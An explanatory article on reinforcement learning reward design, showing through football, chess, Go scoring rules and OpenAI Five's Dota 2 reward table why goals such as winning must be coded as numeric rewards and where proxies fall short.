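# Why machine learning engineers must turn goals such as winning a match into coded rules

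## How does a learning system receive a goal, and why not in plain words?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, code gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim as maximising a numerical reward signal. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, lists uses including backgammon, Go, bidding in advertising markets, and teaching robots to grasp unfamiliar objects.

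A coach can tell a player to win the match, and the player will know roughly what to do. An engineer can't do this with a system trained from scratch. The system has to receive the goal as a number, so the engineer must write code that computes the number, and the details of that code determine what the system learns.

### A football match as code

Suppose engineers want a program to control a football team in a simulator. Several times a second, the program receives a list of numbers giving the positions and speeds of the ball and players and the time remaining. It then outputs an action, such as a pass or a shot. The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action from those numbers. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers (parameters), and its output is a probability for each available action. The environment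 is everything the policy acts on: the pitch, the physics of the ball, the opponents and the referee, if there is one.

The reward function is code that gives a number for what has just happened. For a team that is supposed to win, it can be very short:

```
def reward(match):
    if not match.finished:
        return 0
    if match.our_goals > match.their_goals:
        return 1
    if match.our_goals < match.their_goals:
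        return -1
    return 0
```

*Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives chess the same scheme, with a reward of 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other. Backgammon needs a wider range because players can double the stakes and some wins count for more than others. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the range of its final reward as −192 to +192.

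Training aims at the return, which is the total reward over an episode (here, one match), usually with later rewards counted for less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 1, this is a plain sum. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing. Discounting makes the mathematics and the learning easier, but it also slightly changes the goal. In a game that ends as soon as somebody wins, it makes a quick win worth more than a slow one, even if nobody intended that.

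Russell calls the general arrangement the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. In reinforcement learning, people supply a reward function and a discount factor, and the system learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over all possible chance outcomes.

In a simulator, the eight lines above are nearly a direct translation of "win the match", because the simulator already keeps `our_goals` as a number in memory. On a real pitch, no such variable exists until an engineer sets up cameras and a goal detector, or gets a person to enter goals on a keyboard. From then on, the reward depends on what the detector or the person records.

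### Instructions and scoring rules

The word "rules" causes a good deal of confusion here because it can mean either instructions for what to do in each situation or criteria for scoring what somebody has done.

The World Economic Forum's *What is AI* (2022), an interview with Russell, uses a thermostat as the simplest example of an agent. It follows two rules: if it is too hot, turn the heater off; if it is too cold, turn it on. A programmer could write a football controller the same way, with lines such as "if the ball is at your feet, the goal is within 20 metres and no defender stands between, shoot". Such a controller needs no reward function or training, but its programmer must know how to play football and foresee the situations that will come up. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes a situation that programmers did not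 foresee, in which self-driving cars in San Francisco correctly avoided contact with a moving object but stalled in the street because of a plastic bag in the wind.

A scoring rule rates results without specifying which actions to take. A teaching page from the Gureckis Lab compares reward to the grade on a test, which goes up when the student does well but does not show the student how to answer any question. Similarly, the reward function in the football example includes nothing about passing, shooting or defending. Its author needs to know only how to recognise a win, not how to play. This is the method's main attraction, since people can judge many tasks better than they can explain them. The drawback is that the author no longer decides how the system wins.

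Checkers programs of the 1950s already used both kinds of rule, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The simplest programs gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and played the move with the highest total. The learning programs stopped from time to time to work out which weights best fitted the games they had won, as opposed to those they had lost or drawn. After 10 to 20 hours, they could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer still chose the factors, but the programs used the results of past games to set how much each one counted.

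*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that companies often run learned models in their products alongside explicit rules that prevent unwanted behaviour. But the models themselves learn from scoring rules, which an engineer has to write in place of "win the match".

### Where the number enters training

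The policy gradient is the simplest training method to show in full. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the company's online course in reinforcement learning, implements it in a 128-line program. At each step, the network takes in the current observation as numbers and scores each available action. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program uses these to draw an action at random. The environment returns a new observation, a reward and a flag that marks whether the episode is over. When an episode ends, the program adds up its rewards and attaches the total to every action taken in it. After a batch of episodes, the program updates the network's parameters once and starts a new batch.

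For a single action the change is

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size (a small number the engineer picks), R for the return, and πθ(a | s) for the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is a list with one number for each parameter, and it gives the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely next time. The size of the return affects how far they move, and a negative return reverses the direction.

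Training forms a policy through millions of small updates. Suppose a player has two actions, shoot and pass, each with a score of 0 and therefore a probability of 50%. The two scores are the parameters. If the player shoots, the gradient is +0.5 for the "shoot" score and −0.5 for the "pass" score. If the team goes on to win, the return R is 1, and a step size of 0.1 changes the scores to 0.05 and −0.05, which raises the probability of shooting to about 52.5%. If the team loses, R is −1 and the probability falls to about 47.5%. After a draw, R is 0 and the scores stay the same.

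The formula comes from maximising the average return over all the ways a match might go. The probability of each way is a product of many factors, some belonging to the environment (how the ball bounces, what the opponents do) and some to the policy. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms drop out when the sum is differentiated with respect to θ, because they do not depend on the network's parameters. This leaves only the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities, each multiplied by the return.

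The learning algorithm receives only the number that the reward function returns, so the function's code and the intention behind it have no separate effect on the update. Two reward functions that return the same numbers for the same matches will produce the same training, even if engineers wrote them with different goals in mind.

*Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford course notes, points out that a single return is a noisy estimate of how good each action was, because many unrelated actions share it. For example, a brilliant pass in a lost match counts against passing. OpenAI describes several refinements, such as counting only the rewards that come after an action, or subtracting the policy's average return from that situation. Each refinement replaces the return R with a less noisy value that is still a number.

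Now try to put a sentence in. If "win the match" stands where R stands, the multiplication has no meaning. An engineer could feed the phrase in along with the observations instead, since a computer stores text as numbers anyway. But the parameters of an untrained network are random, so the phrase would push its outputs in some arbitrary direction, and a phrase that is the same in every match carries no information at all. Suppose, then, that the engineer alternates "win the match" with "lose the match". The network could learn to behave differently under the two phrases, but only if the reward function paid for winning under one and for losing under the other, in which case the engineer has had to write both goals in code after all. "Blue" and "green" would have done just as well. (A language model, which has already learned from a vast amount of text how people use such words, is another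 matter.)

### What a listener supplies unasked

When a football coach tells a team to win, the players understand much that the coach leaves unsaid. They know that they have to score more goals than the other side, and that they must obey the referee, not injure anyone and not bribe the goalkeeper. They should probably also stay fit enough to play the next match. If a player broke an opponent's leg, no one would accept the excuse that the coach hadn't forbidden it.

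In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell gives the example of asking someone to fetch a cup of coffee. The request does not mean that fetching coffee should be that person's mission in life, or that it would be fine to kill everybody else in Starbucks to get served before closing time. Both people understand that the other things they care about still matter. But with AI systems as engineers then built them, Russell says, "the algorithms require us to specify everything in the objective". Russell also imagines a system whose task is to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and which finds an efficient chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. If engineers add a clause to protect the oxygen, the reaction might still poison the fish, and if they add another for the fish, it might still harm the seaweed.

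That story is deliberately extreme, but its mechanism is ordinary. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) explains that if a system optimises over n variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. The football reward depends only on two goal counts and a flag for the end of the match, so injuries don't affect it. Training won't necessarily produce a violent team, but the number of injuries will depend on which tactics raise the reward. If hard tackles win the ball slightly more often, the update after each match will make them slightly more likely.

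The environment, rather than the reward, can supply some of what the coach leaves unsaid. If the simulator offers no way to pick up the ball, the team will not handle it. If it includes a referee who sends players off, fouls will hurt the team's score, and training will discourage them. But it will discourage only the fouls that the simulated referee detects, and only as far as they hurt the score. A robot on a real pitch faces fewer such limits.

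The obvious fix is to subtract points for injuries, say 0.1 for each one. But the engineer must then decide exactly how much an injury counts against a win, which no coach ever has to do. Ignoring the discount, a win with nine injuries is now worth 0.1 and a draw with none is worth 0, so the code ranks the win higher. An engineer who finds that unacceptable can raise the penalty to 5. But then a team that is certain to win, with a 50% risk of one injury, has an expected score of −1.5, while a team that stands still and loses without injury gets −1. Training would therefore favour standing still. A penalty between 0.1 and 5 may work well, but code needs an exact number, and common sense doesn't supply one.

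Even if engineers are more thorough, that seems unlikely to be enough for a complicated task. Van Roy notes that there may be infinitely many situations to score, and that conveying all the preferences involved would take too much time and thought. People also don't know about some of their preferences and haven't formed others yet. Russell says in the interview that he has never found out whether durian, a fruit people tend either to love or to find disgusting, is something to look forward to.

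### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Rudner and Toner name three stages at which a goal can go wrong, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer encodes. It might be a mathematical expression that rewards the robot for keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is running.

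The design specification in this example does not include breakage. It uses distance from other objects as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about. The proxy is reasonable because robots that keep their distance knock over fewer glasses. But a robot could satisfy it perfectly and still crack the mug by putting it down too hard.

Rudner and Toner think proxies can work, and much of the progress in machine learning has come on tasks with good-enough ones. For example, "misclassify as few of these training images as possible" has worked well enough as a stand-in for "classify any image correctly". They give three reasons why a good design specification can be hard to find: the objective or its surroundings may be difficult to describe in simple equations; even simple objectives are hard to learn if they take a long series of decisions to reach; and the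 system may meet situations that its designer did not foresee. The second reason differs from the other two because a reward function can express the goal faithfully and still train a poor policy if the system never learns the rewarded behavior. The eight-line football reward could easily fail in this way.

Engineers check for these gaps through verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that the specification captures what people want. For a learned policy, verification means comparing its behaviour with the design specification, and validation means comparing the design specification with the ideal one.

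Software can meet its specification and still fail its requirement, as it did in the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904. Kang gives a simplified account of the crash in *Requirements and Risks*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in the air, so the requirement was that it be available if and only if the plane was on the ground. Software cannot detect this directly and has to rely on sensors, so the specification made reverse thrust available if and only if the wheels were turning. This assumed that wheels turn exactly when a plane is on the ground. On the day of the crash, the runway was wet and the wheels did not turn. When the pilot tried to engage reverse thrust, the software overrode the attempt, and the plane ran off the runway.

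Kang writes the general condition as ENV ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ, which means that the assumptions about the environment, together with the specification, must guarantee the requirement. The slides also cite a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council that attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in code. Most of the others came from poorly understood requirements or usability problems. So people had trouble writing down what they wanted long before machine learning.

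Learning adds a difficulty. An engineer could check the aircraft's software against its specification because the specification described how the software should behave, whereas a reward function only ranks outcomes. The eight lines of the football reward function set no threshold and prohibit nothing, so an engineer can't use them to decide whether a trained policy with an average return of 0.8 meets its specification. Somebody has to write a further specification, such as "never tackles from behind", before there is anything to verify.

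### The advice taker, Wiener's warning and King Midas

Researchers wanted to instruct machines in sentences almost from the start. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) proposed the advice taker, a program whose behaviour people would improve "merely by making statements to it" about its surroundings and what they wanted from it. The statements would be in a formal language rather than English, probably a part of the predicate calculus, so that the program could deduce consequences from them and from what it already knew. The paper notes that people program machines mainly in imperatives, one step after another. McCarthy wanted people to instruct the advice taker as they would a human, mainly with declarative sentences that describe the situation and a few imperatives that say what is wanted, leaving it to draw the conclusions.

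McCarthy also thought it unpromising to let a machine try out arbitrary behaviours and learn from the results, because interesting behaviours are extremely rare among all possible ones, and a change that is simple to describe at a high level ("keep the opposition in checkers") may have no simple counterpart in the machine's internals. He held that a program that is to learn something "must first be capable of being told it". Reinforcement learning instead trains networks to do things that nobody has told them how to do, and often things that nobody knows how to put into words, but it gave up the ability to tell the program things in statements.

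Wiener gave the best-known warning about that exchange in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following May. He said that if people use a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably for them to interfere effectively once it has started, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want and not just a superficial imitation of it. People who quote the warning often leave out the condition about interference, but Wiener thought a wrong purpose was most dangerous when nobody could correct it in time.

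One of Wiener's examples closely resembles the football match. Engineers could not use real nuclear wars to train a machine to conduct one, so they would have to use a war game with rules that define victory. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, Wiener thought it more than likely that the machine would find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival. Engineers today would call the points the reward function and the war game the environment.

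Wiener's literary parallels were the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the bottle and "The Monkey's Paw". Russell added King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that, his food and his family included. Russell made the comparison in a 2014 text and, in the 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, spoke of "the King Midas problem". The name has stuck, and Van Roy still opens with the story. The analogy is imperfect because Midas wished for something foolish in plain words, whereas an engineer may want something sensible and lose part of it when turning it into code. But the optimiser, like whoever granted Midas's wish, works from the request as given.

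Russell concludes that the standard model is a mistake, and that machines should treat the true objective as uncertain and learn about it from people. Russell allows that for artificially defined puzzles and games, it may be appropriate to assume the objective is perfectly known. That assumption is not appropriate for a medical treatment, because the preferences of the patient, the family, the doctors, the insurer and the taxpayer all affect the choice, and nobody has written them down in advance.

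## When can winning be coded almost directly?

Engineers come closest to coding the goal directly in games such as chess and Go. The rulebook defines a win, so code that applies it computes the goal itself rather than a proxy. But even in Go, the engineer must make some decisions, such as how to score a finished board and whether a big win should count for more than a small one.

### AlphaZero's reward

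*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. As in the football example, its reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The reward comes only at the end of the game, so capturing a queen earns nothing. Stockfish, then a champion chess program, evaluated positions with handcrafted features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero used none of these features, and it played 100 games against Stockfish without a loss.

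AlphaZero uses a neural network and a search to choose moves that lead to a good final result. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that have done well so far, or that the network gives a high probability and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there, and the search includes that estimate in the average for every move that led there. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the actual result under the rules instead.

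The program then picks a move in proportion to how often the search tried it. Suppose it tried one move in 600 of the 800 simulations, another in 150 and a third in 50. The probabilities of playing them, π, are then 75%, 19% and 6%. When the game is over, its result z is +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

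The first term pushes v towards the actual result. If similar positions lead to 60 wins and 40 losses, a v of 0.2 gives the smallest average error. The second term pushes the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, which are usually better because the search looks ahead. The last term keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better targets.

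The result does not multiply anything here, as the return did in the policy gradient. It is a target for the network to predict.

### The code behind the reward

The reward depends on a lot of other code. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the knowledge they gave AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The program needed the legal moves in every position and the position each move leads to. It also needed a procedure for scoring the final position and a test for the end of the game, which came when both players passed or after 722 moves (twice the number of points on the board).

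Some of this code goes beyond the game's rules. AlphaZero's training cut off very long chess games and counted them as draws, even if one side was winning. AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked lost, to save computing time. Its designers set the resignation threshold so that it could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned. The −1 for a resigned game came from the program's own estimate, not the final board position.

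The simulator also has to run each game with little computation. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The chess games took nine hours on about 5,000 specialised chips, or roughly 1,400 games a second. The chess simulator is also exact, because it follows the same rules as a real game.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that although AlphaZero's design is general, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Engineers have to supply new rules and train a new network for each game.

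### Scoring a finished game of Go

A chess program can test for checkmate by confirming that the king is in check and the player has no legal moves. Scoring Go is harder. Players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and remove a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

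John Tromp and Bill Taylor wrote rules for scoring Go that require no judgement. Under these rules, as set out in *The game of Go*, a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that "reaches" only their colour. An empty point reaches only one colour if every path from it through neighbouring empty points ends at stones of that colour. A short program can check this by spreading out from each empty point until it hits stones.

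People usually stop earlier, agree on which stones are dead (the opponent could capture them whatever their owner did), remove them and count what is left. Tromp and Taylor allow this as a shortcut, but programs in training have no one to agree with.

The two methods can give different winners. On this 5-by-5 board, X is Black, O is White and neither side has bonus points:

```
5   .  X  O  .  .
4   .  X  O  O  O
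3   X  X  X  O  .
2   .  .  X  O  .
1   O  .  X  O  .
    a  b  c  d  e
```

Suppose each side has played seven stones and Black passes, thinking the game is over. White puts an eighth stone in the corner at a1. Black ignores it and passes again, and White passes too, which ends the game.

Human players would agree that the corner stone is dead, since White cannot save it. With the stone removed, Black has 7 stones and 6 empty points, and White has 7 stones and 5 empty points, so Black wins 13–12.

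Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the stone in the corner counts as a point for White. The three empty points around it now reach both colours, so they count for neither player. Black has 7 stones and 2 empty points, and White has 8 stones and 5 empty points, so White wins 13–9.

Black could have prevented this by capturing the stone, which takes two moves. These moves would not have lowered Black's score, because a black stone in Black's own area scores the same as an empty point there. A forum post, *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?* (2017), gives this as the critical reason developers train Go programs under such rules: a program can capture all the dead stones without changing the result. Training with Tromp-Taylor scores therefore favours clearing the board before passing, and if both players do that, the two methods will nearly always give the same result.

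Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring because the scoring rules people use don't give a well-defined result when a game stops before the players settle the boundaries. But they scored its matches under Chinese rules. So even in Go, the training reward differed slightly from the standard people used to judge the program.

Japanese rules are even harder to code. They count surrounded territory and captured stones, so a player who fills in territory to remove a dead stone can lose points. The open-source program KataGo uses a version of these rules that adds two clean-up phases after the main game. In the second phase, each move earns a point as compensation. Some rare positions still get different results than under the Japanese rulings. KataGo's developer also corrected the rules around the start of 2021 because they mishandled another unusual position, and networks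 trained on the old version may still misjudge it.

### A win or a bigger win

In Go, AlphaZero gets the same +1 for winning by half a point as for winning by 50. (Half points arise because White usually receives a bonus, such as 7.5 points, for moving second.) AlphaGo and programs modelled on it sometimes give away points in the endgame for no apparent reason, and *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the reward. Suppose a program leads by 2.5 points. A move that gives up 2 points still wins, so it earns the same +1 as the best move, and the search has no basis for choosing between them.

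In a Go tournament, giving up points for a safer win is harmless and sometimes sensible. If one move wins by half a point 99% of the time and another wins by 20 points 90% of the time, a player who only needs to win should choose the first. But someone using the program to study Go, or to find out how far ahead they are, will want the move that keeps the most points. The engineer can't tell from the word "win" alone which of these to reward.

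Rewarding only the margin also has problems. Pasqualini and colleagues trained a program to predict the final score difference on a 9-by-9 board instead of the chance of winning. It lost 14 of 15 games to one of the paper's authors, a strong amateur, despite being clearly ahead in several. In balanced positions, it lost games by trying to increase its lead when it could have settled for a narrow win. It was also weaker than a comparable program trained to win.

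This was a single training run on a small board. Although the reward was based on margin, a new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of their test games, so a network that had learned to score more without winning more would have been rejected. The result is decent evidence that a margin reward can produce greedy play, but it doesn't show how good such a player could become.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, combined the two in KataGo. If x is the final score difference, the program tries to maximise the average of

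u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second part depends on the score and is weighted by c, which Wu started at 0.5 and lowered to 0.4 after two days of training. The width of the board is b, and x₀ is the score the network expects at the start of each search. The arctangent is steepest near x₀ and flattens on both sides, so it encourages likely, modest gains and gives little extra reward for unlikely, large ones.

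With c = 0.4, x₀ = 0 and a 19-by-19 board, a half-point win is worth about 1.01, a 20-point win 1.21 and a 100-point win 1.35. The score part always stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so any win is worth more than any loss. But the program may take some risk for a bigger win. For example, a certain half-point win is worth about the same as a 91% chance of winning by 20 points and a 9% chance of losing by half a point. If only winning were rewarded, the certain half-point win would be worth more.

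Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player gets extra stones at the start. In a handicap game, every move may leave the stronger side with almost no estimated chance of winning, so a win-only reward does little to distinguish between them. The score term still separates good moves from bad ones. KataGo became the strongest publicly available Go program, although *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks that defeat it.

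*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) describes an extra reward for score difference as an ad hoc, hand-tuned curve that works well in practice. That seems fair, because nobody could derive 0.4 from the rules of Go, just as nobody could derive the right penalty for an injury from the rules of football.

### Conditions for coding a goal directly

An engineer can code a goal almost directly if four conditions hold:

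- People agree on what counts as success.
- A program can tell from the data it has whether success has occurred.
- Nothing else that people care about is at stake, or the rules of the task already protect it.
- The system can try the task a vast number of times at little cost, in a simulator that closely matches the real thing.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks are easiest to train AI to do, lists similar conditions: agreed answers, fast checks, the ability to run many checks at once, a close match between the check and real quality, and a score that ranks solutions by how good they are. A single game of Go doesn't meet the last condition because the result is only a win or a loss, but the average over many games does. The essay covers side effects only indirectly, through the match between the check and real quality, and for a robot or a car they need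 a separate condition. Even a goal that meets every condition may be hard to learn, for example if games are too long for the win signal to guide training.

Simulated football works fairly well, apart from the problem of injuries and fouls. The simulator can also only approximate how a ball bounces and how bodies move. Real football is far worse for training, because playing 44 million 90-minute matches one after another would take about 7,500 years.

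A program can easily check whether a car has reached the station by comparing its position with the address, but arriving is a small part of what a passenger wants. The car should also avoid crashes, obey the law, keep the ride comfortable and not frighten cyclists, and no rulebook combines these into a final score. An engineer has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a slightly lower risk of a collision. Traffic law limits the options, somewhat as the rules of chess limit moves, but a driver may have to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. A driving simulator also needs a model of how other people behave, and errors in that model will affect what the car learns.

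Writing a good report meets almost none of the conditions. Readers disagree about what makes a report good, and the answer depends on what they need it for. A program can generate millions of drafts, but judging them is slow. According to the verifier's law essay, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for AI coding agents, argues that any automatic check is "only a proxy for human intent, never the intent itself". Go is nearly an exception because its rules define a win, but no such rules define a good report. An engineer could reward length, correct spelling and the number of sources, but a padded, correctly spelled report with 40 irrelevant sources would score well on all three.

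## Why is a correct win signal often not enough?

The eight-line football reward function rewards only winning, but a team trained on it could easily never win. An untrained policy acts almost at random, and two teams of random players will nearly always draw 0–0. A draw doesn't change the parameters, so after a million goalless draws the team plays as badly as it did at the start.

Engineers call a reward sparse if it arrives rarely, for example only when a match ends. A sparse reward makes exploration hard because the system has to succeed by chance before it can learn from success. If scoring takes 20 correct actions in a row, and a random player has a one-in-five chance of picking each one, only one attempt in 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, will produce a goal. At 1,400 attempts a second, the rate at which AlphaZero played chess games in training, the first goal would take about 2,200 years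 on average. Real players can score in many different ways, so the true odds are much better. But the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, while adding computers reduces the time only in proportion to their number.

Sparse rewards also make it hard to work out which of many earlier actions led to a result. This problem, called credit assignment, remains even if every game has a winner.

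### One result for 20,000 decisions

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each defend a base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second, and the program chooses an action on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game. By comparison, a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves and a game of Go about 150.

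Suppose the only reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and that one good decision raises the chance of winning an even game from 50% to 50.1%. This adds 0.002 to the average result, but the result of each game is either +1 or −1. Averaging over n games shrinks the noise to about 1/√n, so it takes around a million games containing that decision before the improvement is twice as large as the noise. In practice, training needs fewer games because a neural network learns from similar situations together, but the signal for each decision is still very weak.

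Discounting reduces the noise at the expense of distant rewards, and the win is usually the most distant of all. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead the training looks by the horizon

H = T / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and T is the game time between decisions, about 0.133 seconds. A horizon of one hour gives γ = 0.99996, and a win 20,000 decisions away keeps 0.99996²⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.45, of its value. With the 180-second horizon of their standard small-scale runs, γ is about 0.9993 and the win keeps less than a millionth of its value. A policy trained on the win alone with that horizon would have almost nothing to aim for until the last part of the game.

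OpenAI Five's horizon started at 1 minute and eventually reached 14. When the researchers resumed training an already skilled version, it won more often with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes than with 3. But even with a 14-minute horizon, a win 20,000 decisions away counts for only about 4% of its full value, so for decisions that far from the end, training relied on rewards that arrive sooner.

### OpenAI Five's 21 rewards

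Berner and colleagues wanted to maximise the probability of beating professional players. In practice, they maximised a reward with 21 terms, which they wrote at the start of the project from team members' knowledge of the game and changed only slightly afterwards:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health | 5 × fraction of full health | Team |
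| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower (tiers 1 to 4) | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking "mega" creeps (stronger computer-controlled soldiers) | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis (an item that revives a hero) | 5 | Team |
| Death of the courier that carries items | −2 | Team |
| Death of the hero | −1 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
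| Last hit (the blow that kills a creep) | −0.16 | Hero |
| Deny (killing a creep on one's own side so the enemy can't profit) | 0.15 | Hero |
| Experience gained | 0.002 per point | Hero |
| Gold gained | 0.006 per unit | Hero |
| Gold spent without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit | Hero |
| Change in the hero's health | 2 × fraction, on a curve | Hero |
| Change in mana (energy for spells) | 0.75 × fraction | Hero |
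| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | Hero |

Many of these rewards arrive within seconds of the action that earned them. Even the reward for destroying a building comes in parts, with two-thirds given as the building loses health and the rest when it falls.

Killing an enemy hero is usually good play, but it carries a reward of −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn their own rewards. The penalty corrects for this partial double counting, and the total for a kill stays positive. The −0.16 for a last hit works the same way and brings its total down to about 0.4. Someone who checked the table line by line could therefore misread what it encourages, because the total reward for an event includes the other rewards that come with it.

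The curve for health makes health worth more when a hero is wounded. Losing the first quarter of full health lowers the reward by about 0.25, while losing the last quarter lowers it by about 0.93, and dying subtracts another 1. The researchers set this curve once and never tuned it.

Taken alone, the weights seem to rank winning oddly low. Destroying a barracks earns more than winning the game, and a hero can match the reward for a win by collecting 833 units of gold. Three further rules adjust the rewards before they reach the training algorithm.

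The zero-sum correction subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If a hero earns 2 while the enemies earn 1.5 on average, the hero receives 0.5. A team therefore gains only when it does better than the other, which is closer to what winning requires. Without this rule, both teams could earn high rewards by collecting gold peacefully for an hour.

Heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on, so they collect many more rewards late in the game. Without an adjustment, training would concentrate on that stage and neglect the opening. The researchers therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. After 45 minutes, the factor is about 0.1, so a barracks is worth 0.6 and a win is still worth 5. This also helps make winning the largest reward again near the end of the game.

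The last rule, "team spirit", sets how far teammates share their rewards. If ρ is what a hero earned and ρ̄ is the average for the team, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Each hero keeps its own reward when τ = 0, and all five receive the average when τ = 1. If one hero earns 5 and the others earn nothing, that hero receives 3.8 and the others 0.3 each at τ = 0.3, while all five receive 1 at τ = 1. Full sharing matches the real goal, because a team wins or loses together, but it makes credit assignment harder, since four heroes receive a reward for something they may have had no part in. The researchers started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. In small tests, no sharing worked best at the very beginning, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better.

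At least one reward term was probably unnecessary. At one stage, the five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane (one of three paths between the bases) and fight whoever came. This brought short-term gains but gave up the resources in the other lanes, so the researchers assigned heroes to lanes and penalised them for leaving. A later comparison found little benefit from the lane assignments.

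### Training on the win alone

Berner and colleagues also trained a small version of the program with only the result as a reward. They lengthened its horizon to one hour because the win would otherwise have had almost no effect on how it learned to play most of the game. To their surprise, it learned to play quite well, reaching a TrueSkill rating of 155. Random play rates 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games. The researchers' hand-scripted program, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, rated about 100, so the win-only version beat it consistently.

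The shaped baseline in the same comparison, which had the full list of rewards and a 180-second horizon, needed far fewer games to reach a given rating. Berner and colleagues call the difference "a large penalty to sample efficiency". In other small-scale tests with the baseline's settings, training passed a rating of 175 within about a week. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the horizon changed too and a longer horizon adds noise. But a win-only run with a short horizon would have been pointless, so it's hard to see how the researchers could have changed the reward alone.

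The win-only policy learned to coordinate fights towards the end but played the opening less effectively. One would expect this if credit assignment were the obstacle, since the opening moves are the furthest from the result.

### Goals and checkpoints in simulated football

Football is in some ways a harder case than Dota. When two copies of a program play Dota against each other, every finished game has a winner, but a weak football team's games may never produce a goal.

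Google Research Football, a 3D simulator from Google for reinforcement learning, offers two rewards. The scoring reward is +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. The checkpoint reward adds a little for bringing the ball closer to the opponent's goal. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses both, in an exercise where an attacker has 200 steps to get past defenders and a goalkeeper. The attacker earns 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each of ten sections of the opponent's half, so an attempt can earn at most 2, with 1 for the goal and 1 for moving the ball forward.

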